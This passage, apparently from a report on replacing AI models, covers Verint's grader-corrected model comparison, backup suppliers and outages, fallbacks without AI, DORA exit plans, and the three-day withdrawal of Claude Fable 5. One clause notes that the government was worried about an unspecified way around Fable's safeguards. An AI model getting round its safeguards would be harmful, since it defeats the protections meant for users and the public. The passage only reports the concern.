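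Let t be the chance that the grader passes a correct answer and f the chance that it passes a wrong one. Allowing for the small sample, Casey and colleagues estimate t at 0.905 and f at 0.375. They assume that any answer is as likely to be right as wrong before the grader sees it, so Bayes' theorem gives

P(correct, if the grader passes it) = t / (t + f) = 0.905 / 1.28 = 0.71

P(correct, if the grader fails it) = (1 − t) / (2 − t − f) = 0.095 / 0.72 = 0.13

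Each pass therefore counts as 0.71 of a correct answer and each fail as 0.13. Verint repeated the calculation with many plausible values of t and f to get a range for the difference between each candidate and Claude 3 Haiku. The table shows the average estimates in percentage points. HotpotQA is a public set of questions.

| Candidate | Verint's questions | HotpotQA | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | −9.3 | −1.3 | Dropped: less accurate |
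| Nova Lite | +0.7 | +2.4 | Dropped: not clearly better |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 | +3.4 | Dropped: not clearly better |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +9.9 | +7.2 | Dropped: too slow |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | +5.6 | +5.5 | Dropped: poor style |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +12.8 | +8.2 | Not chosen: expensive, missing in three regions |
| Qwen3-235B | +9.1 | +5.6 | Not chosen: missing in three regions |
| Nova Pro | +5.6 | +6.8 | Not chosen: expensive, missing in two regions |
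| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 | +4.8 | Chosen for requests that include files |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 | +6.4 | Chosen for everything else |

The true differences are probably larger than these, because a grader that passes some wrong answers narrows the gap between good and bad models, and starting every model at even odds narrows it further. The ranking should still hold unless the grader is more lenient with some models than others. That is possible here, since the grader and the highest-scoring candidate were both Claude models.

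Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically took 1.7 to 1.9 seconds to answer, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 for the old model. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B broke Verint's style rules in 7.5% of its answers to the company's own questions, up from 2.1%. Verint then chose among the five remaining candidates mostly by regional availability. Qwen3-32B was available in all four of the regions outside the United States that Verint lists, Nova Pro in two, and the other three models in one each. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best scores, but Verint rejected it mainly because it wasn't available where the company's customers were.

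Qwen3-32B was also cheaper and faster than the old model, but it couldn't process files, so Verint added Nova 2 Lite. Because Qwen3-32B is open-weight, Verint could keep its own copy and wouldn't have to replace the model when a provider stopped offering it.

The prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku carried over well to Nova 2 Lite. Verint tested five rewrites, some made by hand and some with automatic tools, and none was clearly better than the original on both sets of questions. With one rewrite, the model seemed much more accurate on Verint's own questions, but its share of "I don't know" answers also rose from 2.1% to 7.5%.

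This is good evidence that a careful company can replace a model in a large service without lowering average quality. It is weaker evidence about individual answers, because Verint compared totals and did not count the questions that Claude 3 Haiku got right and its replacement got wrong. Verint also compared the models only in English, although the service handles several languages.

### A second supplier and a rehearsed fallback

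A second supplier for the same task can take over when the main one fails or withdraws a model. Large banks now spread their AI work more widely. Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals* reports that OpenAI's share of their disclosed AI uses fell from about half to about a third by the end of 2025. This drop doesn't show that any bank has two suppliers for the same task.

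Suppose each of two suppliers is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as an outage at a cloud company they both use, the figure rises to about nine and a half hours.

Several suppliers can fail on the same day. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026) reported on September 3 that all three services had stopped working, and *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) described user complaints about Gemini too. The companies identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, so the overlap may have been a coincidence. Customers who leave a failed service can also overload the one they switch to.

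A spare model that nobody uses may not work when somebody needs it, much like the unused version numbers in TLS. A customer can guard against this by sending the spare a small share of real requests, perhaps 5%, and running the regression suite on both models. The customer must then maintain two sets of prompts, which a small company may reasonably decide is too expensive.

If every available model has the same fault, the only adequate fallback is one that doesn't use AI. An organisation can rehearse this fallback by switching the model off for a shift and having staff do the work. The rehearsal shows whether staff can still do it, and gives them some of the practice that Park and colleagues' model suggests they need. It also exposes undeclared consumers of its output. In the earlier example, the finance team that relied on a model's count of urgent tickets without telling anyone would complain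 within a day.

### Exit plans under European law

Companies often put off such preparations because they cost money now and may never be needed. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required them of banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. The act covers digital services in general, including AI models that a firm buys from a supplier.

Before signing a contract for a service that supports a critical or important function, a firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier. It must then have an exit strategy that lets it leave without disrupting its business or harming its clients. The firm must identify alternatives, plan the move and test the plan. The contract must also provide a transition period during which the supplier continues the service. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773*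 (2024) requires each exit plan to be realistic and to allow for long interruptions and the contract ending unexpectedly.

These duties fall on the financial firm, which passes some of them to its supplier by contract. In July 2026, European supervisors issued a statement on the most advanced AI models, mainly about cyber risk. According to the law firm Goodwin's guide *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), the statement puts no new legal duties on AI suppliers, but they should expect more detailed questions from financial customers.

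Supervisors also oversee some suppliers directly. In November 2025, they designated several technology companies as critical, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, according to IBM's *One year into DORA application*. They can fine such a company up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it withholds information or obstructs an inspection, but not for rejecting their recommendations.

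DORA's transition period could conflict with the way providers retire models. A bank that needs four months to validate a replacement can't manage with 60 days' notice, so it has to negotiate for longer. DORA requires the supplier to continue the "service", and it's unclear whether a newer model under the same contract would count. If it doesn't, the law may keep old models running for the customers that depend on them most, which is good for continuity but bad if a model turns out to be faulty.

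An exit plan also needs a good alternative to switch to. Raconteur reports that the Bank of England's AI Consortium discussed how scarce alternatives can be, both for models and for the computers that run them. If ten banks all name the same second supplier, each plan may pass its own test and still fail when all ten banks need that supplier at once.

### When there is no time for notice

Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its public release, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026). On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way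 around Fable's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified a recall.

The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said those who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

The episode shows that a provider can withdraw a leading model without notice. It is a weak test of ossification, because few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. Anthropic's other models also stayed available, so most customers could go back to the model they had used the week before.

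Withdrawing a model that people have used for a year would be much harder. Long notice would reduce breakage, but it would also be less safe because the faulty model would stay in use. The table lists separately the measures that still help when there is no notice.

| Measure | Does it help in an emergency? |
|---|---|
| Longer notice, warnings in API replies | No |
| Planned outages | Only if earlier ones led customers to prepare |
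| Previous version kept ready | Yes, if it doesn't have the fault |
| Varied output format | Somewhat, as software copes better with a substitute |
| Model name in a settings file | Yes, if the customer has already chosen a substitute |
| Visible errors | Yes, people find out at once |
| Regression suite | Yes, if the customer has already run it on the substitute |
| Second supplier | Yes, if it has room and doesn't have the same fault |
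| Rehearsed fallback without AI | Yes, even if every model has the fault |
| Exit plan | Only the parts that cover sudden loss |

The European Central Bank made a similar distinction in a draft guide to cloud services, which an industry group quoted in its comments. Continuity measures keep a service going in the short term, while exit plans do so in the long term. A bank with a good six-month exit plan is still unprepared for an emergency if it has no plan for the first week.

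A provider can promise long notice for ordinary retirements and still be able to withdraw a model immediately if it separately states when it will do so. Customers then know that long notice isn't guaranteed and that they need a substitute they can use the same day. OpenAI partly follows this approach by reserving the right to shorten its notice for safety reasons.

Each customer that prepares to replace a model also makes it easier for the provider to withdraw it. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a 10% chance of serious harm was needed to justify withdrawal, but with better substitutes a 2% chance was enough.
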